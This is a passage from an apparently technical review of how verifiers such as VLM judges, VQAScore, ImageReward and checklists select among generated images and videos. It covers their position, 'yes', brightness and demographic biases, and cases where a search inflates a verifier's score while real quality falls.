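A generated video can also pass every question because the verifier never receives the frames where something goes wrong. A clip can have 81 frames, and a VLM or preference model usually scores only a sample of them. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark that scores generated videos with lists of questions, uses two samples. For questions about whether objects and scenes stay the same, the VLM gets 16 frames spread evenly over the clip. For questions about smooth motion, flicker and physics, it gets about 12 closely spaced frames from the start, on the grounds that motion faults are easiest to see there. A brief glitch can fall between the evenly spaced frames, and the motion sample leaves out faults near the end of the clip, such as a leg that bends backward.

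VLMs often fail to combine the relevant frames even when they are all available. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) used a shell game in which an object moves among three cups. A VLM scored written accounts of where the object had been, using token probabilities as in VQAScore. In the cases that met the study's criteria, from this game and a similar one with switches, the correct account scored higher than one with a wrong starting position 85% to 96% of the time. When the false account was wrong only in the middle, the rate fell to between 46% and 58%, close to guessing.

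In a separate test on 400 natural videos, Weng and Huang shuffled the frames, and accuracy changed by at most 5.62 points. The models evidently made little use of the order of events. Writing out reasoning first greatly helped three of four models in the games, where the frames showed every event, but produced no significant gain on natural video. These tests used written claims about videos, and the videos were not candidates in a search, so the results show a weakness but not how often a search would exploit it.

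### What searches over videos selected

In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did measure the result of a search. They used the benchmark Physics-IQ, where a generator continues a real scene for five seconds and is scored on how closely the result matches the real recording. They generated 16 candidates per scene. In two of the searches, the verifier was a VLM that answered yes or no to a single question about whether the video showed good physics, and the verifier's score was the strength of its "yes". A third search used WMReward, which is based on V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts upcoming frames in an abstract form. WMReward is high when the video continues as that model predicts.

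| Generator | No search | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | WMReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLDM | 27.8 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 32.9 |
| MAGI-1 | 29.8 | 25.0 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Wan2.2 | 38.3 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 44.4 |
| Sora 2 | 42.3 | 38.7 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| MAGI-1, starting from a video clip | 55.2 | 54.7 | 54.4 | 60.3 |

The first four rows start from a single image. Selecting with Qwen2.5-VL scored worse than choosing at random in every row. This fits the definition of verifier hacking, since the search maximized the VLM's confidence in the physics while the measured physics got worse. Qwen3-VL did about as well as a random choice. For MAGI-1 starting from an image, Qwen2.5-VL mostly hurt the timing of motion. The overlap with the real motion in both place and time fell from 0.146 to 0.093, while the overlap in place alone fell only from 0.252 to 0.241. A plausible continuation can lose points for differing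 from the recording, but that affects all the verifiers.

WMReward's gains show that better videos were available among the same number of candidates. WMReward doesn't use the prompt, so its weakness is nearly the opposite of a checklist's. In a search over eight MAGI-1 videos per text prompt, the share that a VLM evaluator rated physically consistent rose from 25.0% to 32.8%, but the share it rated faithful to the prompt fell from 54.4% to 45.3%.

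WMReward can also rank videos higher merely because they are easy to predict. In *SPAR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show it ranking less plausible videos above ones in which a cup crumples under a load or a sheet of paper tears. Their correction repeats single frames of each candidate to make motionless clips, measures the prediction error on those clips, and scores the original candidate relative to that baseline. They also adjust how the errors are weighted across the image and over time. With three candidates per prompt or scene, the full method scored 44.5 on a revised version of Physics-IQ, compared with 42.9 for WMReward and 40.6 for a random choice. On PhyGenBench, another physics benchmark, the full method scored 65.0, while WMReward scored 61.9, no better than the 62.1 for a random choice.

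Preference models can also reward a lack of motion. *CachedSearch* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) speeds up video search by reusing computations between denoising steps, which reduced the average motion in the draft videos by 3.1% at the normal setting and 8.0% at a more aggressive one. ImageReward, applied to eight frames per video, scored these calmer drafts higher than the full versions. So did VideoScore, a preference model built for video, so scoring frames one by one can't be the whole explanation. The loss of motion came from reusing computations, not from the search, but a search using either model would not select against it. *CachedSearch* therefore uses the drafts only to pick a winner, which it then generates again in full.

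In *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search*, Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) warn of the same effect with simpler measures. Selecting only for consistency between frames, or only for the quality of single frames, can reduce motion, since a still image repeated for five seconds is perfectly consistent. In their best-of-64 searches, relying on one measure often led to over-optimization. They instead combined six measures, including one for the amount of motion, and chose the weights to match a VLM's ratings. Prompts describing fast action needed more weight on motion than prompts for quiet scenes.

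None of these searches used a checklist, and VLM verifiers don't always fail on motion. In *Verify Before You Generate* (2025), a VLM chose among rough sketches of the planned motion before the generator made the final video. The selected plans improved temporal coherence on motion measures that weren't used in the selection. A sketch leaves out most of the visual detail, which may make the movement easier for a VLM to judge, but the generator can still fail to follow the plan.

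## Leanings of the judge that a search can pick up

A VLM judge can favor an image for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as its place in a list of candidates or its brightness. Order matters only when the judge sees several images at once, and a tendency to answer "yes" matters for single questions and checklists. The look of an image, the generator that made it and the people in it can affect scores in any judging format.

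For best-of-N to exploit a judge's leaning, the candidates must also differ in the favored feature. If all the images for a prompt are equally bright, the search can't select for brightness. Most studies of these leanings test judges on fixed images, which shows that a leaning exists but not that a search would exploit it.

### Order in comparisons

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, asked five VLM judges which of two edited images was the better edit, then swapped the images and asked again. For the least stable judge, Qwen3.5-Plus, the swap changed 60.9% of the verdicts, while repeating the question in the same order changed 10.5%. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), swapping two written answers also produced inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of cases, depending on the model.

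Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, measured what this does to the image a user receives. The test used 300 prompts about life in ten countries, with three or four images per prompt from different generators. People had already rated each image from 0 to 1 on how well it matched its prompt. The judge saw all the images for a prompt together, in three different orders, and picked one each time.

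Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first image in 48.8% of calls, compared with 27.8% if its choices were spread evenly across positions. Its choice changed with the order of the images for 59.7% of prompts. For a prompt about a family lunch in Chile, it picked whichever image came first, so its choice was rated 0.00, 0.50 or 0.83 depending on the order. With the images in their original order, its choices had an average rating of 0.770, compared with 0.730 for a random choice and 0.929 for the best image available. The bias remained when Seo simplified the answer format and when neutral codes replaced the labels A, B, C and D.

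The larger Qwen3-VL-8B chose better images and showed almost no preference for the first position, which it picked in 27.3% of calls. But its choice still changed with the order of the images for 43.0% of prompts.

The order in which a judge sees two images can decide a tournament between equally good images. Suppose 16 such images enter a knockout and the judge picks the first image of a pair 70% of the time. If the software always shows the image with the lower file number first, image 1 is shown first in all four rounds and wins the tournament with probability $0.7^4$, or 24%. Image 16 is always shown second and wins with probability $0.3^4$, or 0.8%. In a fair tournament, each image would have a 6.25% chance. Shuffling each pair removes the advantage of a low file number, but the random order then decides many of the matches.

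In Seo's test, the 4B judge changed its choice for 62.8% of the prompts whose images had the most similar ratings and for 53.6% of those whose images differed most in rating, so the effect is not limited to close contests.

Judging each pair in both orders cancels a constant advantage for one position. Suppose image A leads image B by half a point on the Bradley–Terry scale, and being shown first adds one point to an image's score. An unbiased judge would pick A 62% of the time. The biased judge picks A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, A wins both 31% of the time and B wins both 11%. Accepting only a winner that both orders agree on therefore removes most of the wrong verdicts, but it leaves the other 58% of pairs undecided. Huang and colleagues likewise conclude that this rule filters out unstable verdicts without resolving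 them.

Whether to discard choices when the three orders disagree depends on the judge. The 4B judge's choice was rated 0.141 above a random choice when all three orders agreed, but its choice in the original order was rated 0.030 below random when they disagreed. The 8B judge's choice was still 0.068 above random when the orders disagreed, so discarding it would lose useful information. For the 4B judge, voting over the three orders raised the average gain on all prompts from 0.039 to 0.065 but took about 2.6 times as long.

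Adding a second judge with the same position bias does not replace judging the images again in a different order. Seo also tested the small SmolVLM2, which picked an image from the first two positions 93.3% of the time. When SmolVLM2 and the 4B judge agreed, the images they chose were worse than randomly chosen ones.

Seo's results show real selection, but from only three or four images per prompt. In a larger search, position bias would mostly waste computation. The search assigns the positions, so drawing more candidates doesn't produce images that suit the bias better. Position bias makes the choice more random, but it doesn't reduce accuracy as the pool grows the way verifier hacking does.

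### A tendency to answer "yes"

A lenient judge can easily score well on checklists, because the expected answer is nearly always "yes". Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, examined this problem in TIFA, DSG and a related method, VPEval. The language model's instructions lead it to write questions whose correct answer is "yes" or, for multiple choice, the first option. Earlier research had found that visual question answering models give both answers very often. Ross and colleagues didn't measure how often this happened in their own tests, but they note that a program that always prints "yes" could get a high score without using the image.

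They then replaced the VLM with a language model that received only the questions, and its scores were just below those of the VLM. But when they gave the VLM a random image instead of the generated one, scores fell sharply. The VLM therefore did use the image, at least when the image was plainly wrong. Wrong images in a search are usually much closer to the prompt than a random image is.

The models in that study are old, but the problem persists. Even the better judges in Ban and colleagues' test accepted 15% to 19% of the wrong details. In *V-FAT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading VLMs on cases where the wording or common knowledge suggested one answer and the image showed another, and accuracy dropped considerably. A question such as "Is the laptop green?" also suggests an answer, though less strongly than the misleading instructions in some of those tests.

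Related evidence comes from judges of text. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had VLMs rate written answers to questions about images, then swapped each image for an unrelated one. A good judge should lower its rating, since the answer no longer fits the image. Gemini 3 Pro's ratings fell by 96% of the largest possible drop on average, Qwen3-VL-8B's by 62% and GPT-5.1's by only 30%. These rates may not apply to judging generated images, because the written answers could seem convincing on their own, whereas a checklist gives the judge only a question.

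A constant tendency to say "yes" leaves VQAScore's ranking unchanged. A checklist that counts yes-or-no answers is more vulnerable because the tendency turns some failures into passes. In the earlier example with ten questions, the VLM accepted 10% of wrong details, and 25% of the images with perfect scores were correct. If it accepts 50% of wrong details, only about 6% of the images with perfect scores are correct. If it answers "yes" to everything, every image gets a perfect score and the search chooses at random.

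The search can do worse than random selection when the judge's bias depends on the image. A green reflection on a silver laptop may lead the judge to answer "yes" when asked whether the laptop is green. If such images pass more often than correct ones, a larger pool gives the search more of them to choose from.

Ross and colleagues suggest adding questions whose correct answer is "no". For a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza, the verifier could ask "Is the laptop silver?" and "Is the laptop to the right of the pizza?" A judge that always answers "yes" would fail these questions. The verifier could also take the judge's tendency to say "yes" to the true statement and subtract its tendency to say "yes" to the false one, which would cancel a constant bias. This doesn't help if the VLM can't tell left from right, but nearly equal answers to the two questions would at least expose the problem.

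Ratings can also be too lenient. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a VLM's ratings of how closely images matched their prompts agreed fairly well with people's ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.70. But the VLM deducted too little for unreadable text, misaligned layouts and other visual defects that people consistently marked down.

Even ordinary sampling can exploit a judge's tendency to say "yes", because the images for one prompt differ in which details are wrong and how obvious the errors are. In Bhatnagar's study, three VLM judges, including one from another model family and one larger model, passed far more of the wrong images that a VLM had selected by best-of-16 than of the wrong images from a generator trained with reinforcement learning. This result doesn't show whether the judges tended to say "yes" or failed to detect the errors, but both have the same effect on the search.

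### Brightness, color and other surface features

A change in lighting can raise an image's score without changing what the image shows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, tested this on 500 images, with 100 each of people, animals, illustrations, indoor scenes and outdoor scenes. To vary how well the images matched their prompts, they changed some elements of the prompt before generating the image and scored the result against the original prompt. They then altered the lighting, tone or framing, retouched faces, or added text and markings. Eight VLM judges rated the images before and after these edits.

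The table gives the change in average score for brighter versions of the images.

| Images | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4.2% | −2.2% | +4.9% | +15.8% |
| Animals | +6.4% | +0.6% | +3.0% | +15.1% |
| Illustrations | +4.3% | −1.4% | +4.3% | +0.4% |
| Indoor scenes | +3.1% | +13.7% | +1.9% | +12.3% |
| Outdoor scenes | −0.1% | +1.7% | 0.0% | +10.1% |

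The changes were small in absolute terms because many of the averages were low. GPT-4.1's average for animals, for example, rose from 1.17 to 1.25. Added text and markings sometimes had much larger effects, more than doubling LLaVA-1.5's average for two kinds of images. Retouched faces raised the average scores of four judges and lowered those of the other four.

Using a larger model didn't reliably help. Averaged over image types and alterations, GPT-4o scored the altered images higher in 68% of combinations and GPT-4o-mini in 65%. Changing the instructions made little difference to how GPT-4.1-mini scored brightened images. Brightening raised its scores by 5.9% under the standard instructions, 6.2% when it was told to ignore superficial changes, and 5.7% when it reasoned step by step. The same model also picked altered images more often in pairwise comparisons, even after Hwang and colleagues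 averaged the results over both presentation orders.

Some of these increases may be justified, since a brighter image can show a requested object more clearly. Huang and colleagues point out that the earlier study didn't check whether its alterations left quality unchanged. They used other models and human annotators to check this in their own test on edited images. Stronger colors never changed the ratings by more than the judges' normal variation. They also had little effect on pairwise choices, as did an aesthetic filter. But a sticker covering at most 4% of the image changed ratings more than any adjustment to the whole image did.

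Lighting, contrast and color vary from seed to seed, so best-of-N could select for them. The variation is probably smaller when the prompt specifies a time of day or a style. Stray text and markings are rarer, except when the prompt asks for something like a poster or a street sign. Neither study ran a search, so the evidence covers only fixed images. A small bonus for brightness probably won't make up for a missing object, but it can decide between 20 images that match the prompt equally well. The selected images would then tend to look alike without being less faithful to the prompt.

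### Which generator made the image

A judge's preference for a particular generator matters when a search pools images from several generators, or when an evaluator compares the generators. It can't affect the choice in an ordinary best-of-N search, because all the candidates come from one generator.

The best evidence for such a preference comes from text. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 VLMs each caption 4,500 photographs and then score one another's captions. A model might rate its own captions highly just because they are good, so the researchers adjusted the scores for how strict each judge was and how well each model's captions did overall. All 12 models still favored their own captions, and some favored those of related models.

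Koyama and colleagues suspect that a model rates text more highly when it would have been likely to write that text itself. This explanation is hard to apply to a VLM that judges pictures from a separate diffusion model, because the VLM doesn't generate pictures. It could apply where one model both makes and judges the content. In *EduIllustrate* (2026), which tested illustrated teaching material, Gemini scored its own work 9.2% higher than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5 favored its own by 20.6%. The material included text, so it is unclear how much the pictures contributed to these gaps.

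For generated images, *VIF-Bench* (2026) found little sign that judges favor their own developer's models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked the image generators in the same order. GPT-5 gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 an average of 7.55 out of 10, and Gemini gave it 7.65. Gemini also scored other generators higher than GPT-5 did, so the raw scores don't rule out a slight preference, but any such preference was too small to change the ranking.

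In Seo's test, the 4B judge chose from a mixed pool and, over all three orders, picked GPT-Image in 57.9% of calls, about twice as often as chance. People also rated GPT-Image highest, so this looks mostly like a response to quality. Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had similar human ratings (0.639 and 0.660), but the judge picked them in 8.4% and 17.6% of calls, respectively. That difference might reflect a preference for one generator's style, but the test wasn't designed to separate style from quality.

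### The people in the picture

For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", the race and gender of the person should not affect the score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of images that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender, though details such as earrings or the background sometimes differed too. Five scorers, including VQAScore, ImageReward and HPS, rated the images against the same prompts.

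The preference models ImageReward and HPS ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest. The order stayed the same when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest".

VQAScore's differences were smaller. It ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones, which suggests that the VLM associates good qualities with White people and bad ones with Black people. This bias is harder to notice than the preference models' bias because it can cancel out in an average over positive and negative prompts.

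The scorers tended to favor men in mostly male jobs and women in mostly female jobs, in line with US employment statistics. They also scored men higher in many jobs where women are the majority, but the reverse didn't happen. These differences were weaker when uniforms and surroundings showed the person's occupation. Generated images of doctors usually include such clues, so the effect in a search may also be weaker.

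Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested how optimization acts on such preferences. They started from noise that produced a person of a known group, then used gradients to change the noise and raise the score. The prompts named only an occupation and its setting. Among images that started with a non-White person, 76.1% showed a White person after optimization for ImageReward and 89.2% for HPS. With a control score based only on fine image detail, the figure was between 10% and 33%, depending on the starting group. An automatic classifier assigned the groups, so these figures include its errors. In a related test with PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The published optimization results don't include VQAScore, so the evidence for that verifier comes only from fixed images.

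Gradient-based search can change the person in an image, but best-of-N can only choose among the people the generator produces. Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for suitable starting noise because generators produce little variety for neutral prompts. If all 16 candidates for "a doctor" show White men, the verifier's preference cannot affect the race or gender of the person selected.

When the candidates vary, even a modest preference in the verifier can change which images a search selects. Suppose that 10% of a generator's images show a person from one group, and that the verifier scores them 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. If the scores are normally distributed, that group appears in about 6% of the images selected by best-of-16 and about 4% of those selected by best-of-256. The share falls with more candidates because a small difference in average score becomes a larger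 difference in how often each group gets the highest scores. None of these studies measured this effect in a real best-of-N search.

In the closest test of selection, Seo recorded what share of annotators saw a stereotype in each image. The average was 12.5% for a random choice and 14.8% for the 4B judge's choices in the original order. Most of the increase came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, whose images had the highest stereotype ratings. The judge picked that generator for 41.3% of prompts in the original order but in only 17.6% of calls over all three orders, probably because its images usually came first in the original order. With a vote over the three orders, the increase shrank to 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the apparent preference for stereotypes was therefore probably a preference for the image shown first.

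## Which verifier chooses better images at large sample budgets

A fair comparison of verifiers needs an outcome measure that none of them optimized. Human ratings come closest, but people have mostly rated images from small pools. For pools of hundreds or thousands of images, published results rely on automatic evaluators, some of which have a lot in common with the verifiers they are used to assess.

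### Nine candidates and human ratings

For *GenAI-Bench*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024) generated nine images with DALL-E 3 and nine with SDXL for each of 800 prompts. Three annotators rated every image from 1 to 5 for how well it matched its prompt. Each verifier then chose one image per prompt. The table shows how much higher the average human rating was for the chosen images than for a random choice. Basic prompts involve objects, attributes and relations, while advanced ones also require counting, comparison or logic.

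| Verifier | DALL-E 3, basic | DALL-E 3, advanced | DALL-E 3, all | SDXL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest human rating | +0.38 | +0.69 | +0.58 | +0.65 |
| VQAScore | +0.11 | +0.28 | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| DSG | +0.10 | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.09 |
| PickScore | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| ImageReward | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.14 |
| HPSv2 | +0.09 | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| CLIPScore | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

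With DALL-E 3, selecting images with VQAScore produced 2.4 times the gain of selecting with DSG and 3.7 times the gain of selecting with PickScore. With SDXL, the ratios were 2.9 and 1.5, so the paper's summary of a two- to threefold advantage is only a rough guide. Nearly all of VQAScore's lead with DALL-E 3 came from advanced prompts. On basic prompts, the results for VQAScore, DSG, PickScore and HPSv2 were within 0.02 of one another.

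The verifiers also differed in how much they gained from a larger pool. When the pool of DALL-E 3 images grew from three to nine, VQAScore's gain rose from 0.13 to 0.22. The larger pool contained better images, since the gain from picking the highest-rated image rose from 0.36 to 0.58, but the gains of ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 stayed at 0.05, 0.06 and 0.04. With SDXL, the gains of these three preference models grew by 0.04 to 0.06, so their gains don't always level off at three images.

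The values in the top row are probably somewhat too high because the same ratings are used to pick the image and to evaluate it. An image rated too high by chance is more likely to be picked, and the same error then inflates its evaluation.

Two features of the test favored VQAScore. First, annotators rated only how well each image matched its description, so a preference model got no credit for choosing a more beautiful or coherent image. Second, although the study's metric comparison used the same VLM, CLIP-FlanT5, for DSG and VQAScore, DSG counts yes-or-no answers, which easily produces ties among nine images. VQAScore uses the probability of "Yes" and rarely ties. Kamath and colleagues later found that splitting the prompt beats asking a single question on newer open VLMs, if the score keeps the answer probabilities. The 2024 result is therefore evidence against checklists that only count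 answers, but much weaker evidence against checklists in general.

*GenAI-Bench* also found that VQAScore disagreed with people when it miscounted large numbers of objects, overlooked small details or misread ambiguous prompts, for example by accepting two pairs of shoes for "two shoes". A pool of thousands of images offers many more chances to exploit such mistakes than a pool of nine.

### 2,048 candidates and GenEval's own checker

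Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA 1.5*, searched through 2,048 images per prompt. They first tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as verifiers, but the ratings varied from run to run, and both models strongly favored the first image when given several at once. Xie and colleagues therefore trained VILA-Judge, a VLM with 2 billion parameters, to answer yes or no to whether an image matches its prompt. The search compares images in pairs and picks one with a "yes" over one with a "no". If both images get the same answer, the model's confidence decides.

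The table gives the GenEval scores before and after the search, for SANA 1.5 and for the much older generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Category | SANA 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 0.93 → 1.00 | 0.39 → 0.97 |
| Counting | 0.86 → 0.97 | 0.31 → 0.93 |
| Colors | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.72 → 0.96 |
| Position | 0.59 → 0.96 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| Colors of two objects | 0.65 → 0.87 | 0.06 → 0.62 |
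| Overall | 0.81 → 0.96 | 0.42 → 0.87 |

Selecting images with VILA-Judge raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's position score from 4% to 75%, which moves the odds of a correct image from 1:24 to 3:1. By the ceiling formula, a pass/fail verifier could do this only if it passed images that GenEval counts as correct at least 72 times as often as the others. The best judges in Ban and colleagues' test accepted about 15% of wrong details. A pass/fail verifier that passed 15% of incorrect images would reach only about 22%, even if it never rejected a correct one.

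VILA-Judge probably did so well because its training labels came from GenEval's own toolkit. Xie and colleagues wrote 15,654 prompts in the style of the benchmark, generated 160 images for each, and used the toolkit to mark each image right or wrong. They left out the benchmark's test prompts and used images from another generator, FLUX-schnell, so VILA-Judge couldn't memorize the answers.

The result therefore confirms that for nearly every prompt the pool contained images that pass GenEval, and that a small VLM can predict GenEval's results on new prompts and new generators. It can't confirm that the chosen images are correct where GenEval is wrong. If the toolkit's object detector counts two overlapping apples as one, VILA-Judge's training labels contain that mistake. The search may then return such an image, and GenEval will count it as correct. GenEval also doesn't check anatomy, style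 or overall coherence, and Xie and colleagues scored the searched images on GenEval alone.

Before the search, SANA 1.5 was also fine-tuned on images that the toolkit had accepted, which raised its score from 0.72 to 0.81. Bucciarelli and colleagues also trained their verifiers on labels from GenEval's checker, so their gains on GenEval, with two to six candidates, need the same caution. Neither study compared its VLM with a scalar preference model, so they show how far search can raise a benchmark score but not which family of verifier chooses better images.

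### 195 candidates, five verifiers

*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared the verifier families on a large pool. Each verifier chose from 195 images per prompt on T2I-CompBench++, an extended version of T2I-CompBench. The generator, Infinity-2B, builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine instead of by diffusion, but best-of-N works the same way.

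| Prompts | No search | Beauty model | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Average rank of these three | LLaVA-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Shape | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Spatial | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Counting | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
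| Complex | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

LLaVA-OneVision is a VLM with 7 billion parameters, and this version was fine-tuned to judge how well images match prompts. On spatial prompts, such as "a giraffe on the right of a wallet", the images it chose scored 0.07 higher than the next-best verifier's and 0.09 higher than ImageReward's. Using ImageReward to choose from 195 images was hardly better on these prompts than generating just one. On color, shape and texture, ImageReward's choices scored 0.02 higher than the VLM's. All these scores came from the benchmark's own models, with an object detector grading the spatial prompts.

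ImageReward's small lead on attributes may come from ties. LLaVA-OneVision gives a yes-or-no verdict, and many of the 195 images get a "yes", which causes the same problem as tied ratings. In a second test with the same number of images, Riise and colleagues used the VLM to remove wrong images and ImageReward to choose among those that tied. The combination scored 0.84 on color, 0.61 on shape and 0.75 on texture, level with ImageReward alone at 0.84, 0.62 and 0.74. It also kept most of the VLM's advantage elsewhere, with 0.35 on spatial prompts and 0.64 on counting, so it lost little in any category compared with the better single verifier.

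ImageReward scores an image in 25 milliseconds, while the VLM takes 500. Generating each image took 800 milliseconds, however, so the total time per image was about 0.83 seconds with ImageReward and 1.3 seconds with the VLM. In the time a search with the VLM covers 195 images, a search with ImageReward could cover about 307. The extra images are unlikely to close the spatial gap, since going from one image to 195 had raised ImageReward's spatial score by only 0.01. The VLM's slower scoring would matter far more with a generator that takes a few milliseconds per image.

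ImageReward's weakness on spatial prompts varies by generator. In the T2I-CompBench test by Ma and colleagues, with 64 images per prompt from FLUX.1-dev, ImageReward raised the spatial score from 0.243 to 0.315. They didn't test a VLM as a verifier, so it is unclear whether one would have kept its lead in this test.

Riise and colleagues also tried making the generator's output more varied in a guided search with ImageReward as the verifier. The counting score rose from 0.62 to 0.64, while the spatial score fell from 0.30 to 0.29. These differences are small, but they are consistent with extra variety helping only if the verifier can identify which of the new images are correct.

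### When a verifier raises its own score

Searching over more images raises the verifier's own score for the chosen image on average, because the highest score in a larger pool can't be lower than the highest score in a part of it. This happens even if the verifier ignores the images and returns random numbers, in which case the chosen images don't get any better. If those numbers follow a normal distribution, the best of 8 is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 is 2.5 above it.

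A large rise therefore doesn't prove hacking, and neither does a larger rise for one verifier than for another. Rawal and colleagues measured a 270% gain when ImageReward both chose and evaluated the images, with the score rising from 0.331 to about 1.22. Only differences between ImageReward scores have meaning, so adding 1 to every score would leave each choice the same but shrink the gain to 67%.

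It is more useful to let other verifiers choose the images and then score their choices with ImageReward. The average ImageReward score rose only to about 0.65 when HPSv3 chose the images and to about 0.59 when VQAScore did. Roughly two thirds of the rise under ImageReward's own selection was therefore specific to ImageReward. That share could reflect real quality that the other two verifiers miss or a preference unrelated to quality, and these scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

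The images support the second explanation. Rawal and colleagues observed that the images ImageReward selected converged on a narrow style regardless of the prompt, while those selected by the other verifiers were more varied and more faithful. They judged this by eye and didn't measure the narrowing. ImageReward's early plateau also suggests it hardly distinguished among the top images. With the general VLM as verifier, the average ImageReward score kept rising slowly over the full 300 seconds.

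That VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, improved every measure by 6% to 14%, and adding comparisons to its ratings raised the scores further. It never had the largest gain on any measure, because each one rose most when it was used to select the images. A verifier that improves measures it didn't optimize is more likely to be choosing better images. The measures aren't fully independent, though, since VQAScore also relies on a VLM's answer to a question about the prompt.

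If a verifier were being hacked, its own score would rise with the number of images (N) while outside measures stalled or fell. Riise and colleagues varied N on DrawBench, so we can look for this pattern in their results. The table shows best-of-54 and best-of-390.

| Verifier | Images | Beauty score | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 6.06 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Beauty model | 54 | 6.92 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
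| Beauty model | 390 | 7.19 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| CLIPScore | 54 | 5.91 | 0.78 | 1.08 |
| CLIPScore | 390 | 5.83 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| ImageReward | 54 | 6.06 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| ImageReward | 390 | 6.11 | 0.72 | 1.52 |

The beauty model fits the pattern best. Its own score kept rising, while both measures that take the prompt into account fell below their values without search. Selecting by CLIPScore improved ImageReward's score at first but lowered the beauty score somewhat. With ImageReward as the verifier, searching seven times as many images raised its own score by another 0.11 but left CLIPScore unchanged. Faithfulness to the prompt seems to have stopped improving, although CLIPScore is too crude to rule out a small gain.

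The verifiers made different errors on the prompt "a metallic ring and a fluffy hat". From 390 candidates, the beauty model chose an attractive image without a ring. The other verifiers, including CLIPScore and ImageReward, chose images that followed the prompt more closely but had badly drawn hands.

In a separate test with up to 500 images per prompt, Riise and colleagues found that the expected top score from ImageReward, CLIPScore and the beauty model grew roughly with the logarithm of the pool size. Each doubling of the pool adds about the same amount to the score, so going from 250 images to 500 adds about as much as going from 4 to 8. Even if quality rises with the score, a large search gains little for the computation it takes, and if quality doesn't, the search also has more chances to pick images that the scorer overrates.

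### Averaging several verifiers

An image that gets a high score through one verifier's mistake will often get an ordinary score from another. Ma and colleagues used this idea in an ensemble of a beauty model, CLIPScore and ImageReward. The three scores have different scales, so the ensemble ranks the candidates separately by each score and keeps the image with the best average rank. Suppose one image ranks 1st, 60th and 50th out of 96, and another ranks 5th, 8th and 10th. Their average ranks are 37 and 7.7, so the ensemble prefers the second, although no verifier ranks it first.

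On DrawBench, with 96 images per prompt, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash as the evaluator. It rated each chosen image from 0 to 100 for accuracy to the prompt, originality, visual quality, internal consistency and emotional resonance, and the final score was the average.

| Verifier | Gemini's rating |
|---|---|
| No search | 84.29 |
| Beauty model | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 |
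| Ensemble | 88.18 |

The ensemble did best, but on T2I-CompBench ImageReward alone beat it in all six categories, for example by 0.627 to 0.596 on shape and 0.736 to 0.720 on texture. T2I-CompBench measures only whether the image is correct, while several of Gemini's five criteria reward an attractive or striking picture. Selecting for beauty alone had lowered the T2I-CompBench texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, so the beauty model probably lowered the ensemble's scores on that benchmark.

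The best verifier therefore depends on what the evaluator measures, even with the same generator and search. In Riise and colleagues' test, the ensemble again fell behind ImageReward on attributes but did slightly better on spatial prompts, scoring 0.29 to ImageReward's 0.27. An ensemble protects best against mistakes that only one of its members makes. None of these three models reliably recognizes spatial relations, and averaging their ranks did little to correct that.

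### Separate questions during the search

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Keystone*, tested a question-decomposition verifier inside a search that judges images long before they are finished. At every denoising step, the generator estimates the clean image, which gives a blurry preview. After 8 of 40 steps, the preview often shows how many objects there will be and where. Most verifiers were trained on finished images and misread these previews, so a search that uses them early tends to discard the wrong candidates.

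Keystone turns the prompt into questions of several types, and an off-the-shelf model called Jev answers them with a probability for each allowed answer:

- Presence: is there at least one dog?
- Count: are there exactly four bananas, and are there five or more?
- Color: is the bench red? If two objects have different colors, the model chooses each color from a list.
- Position: is the dog left of the bench? The model also draws a box around each object, and a formula compares the boxes.

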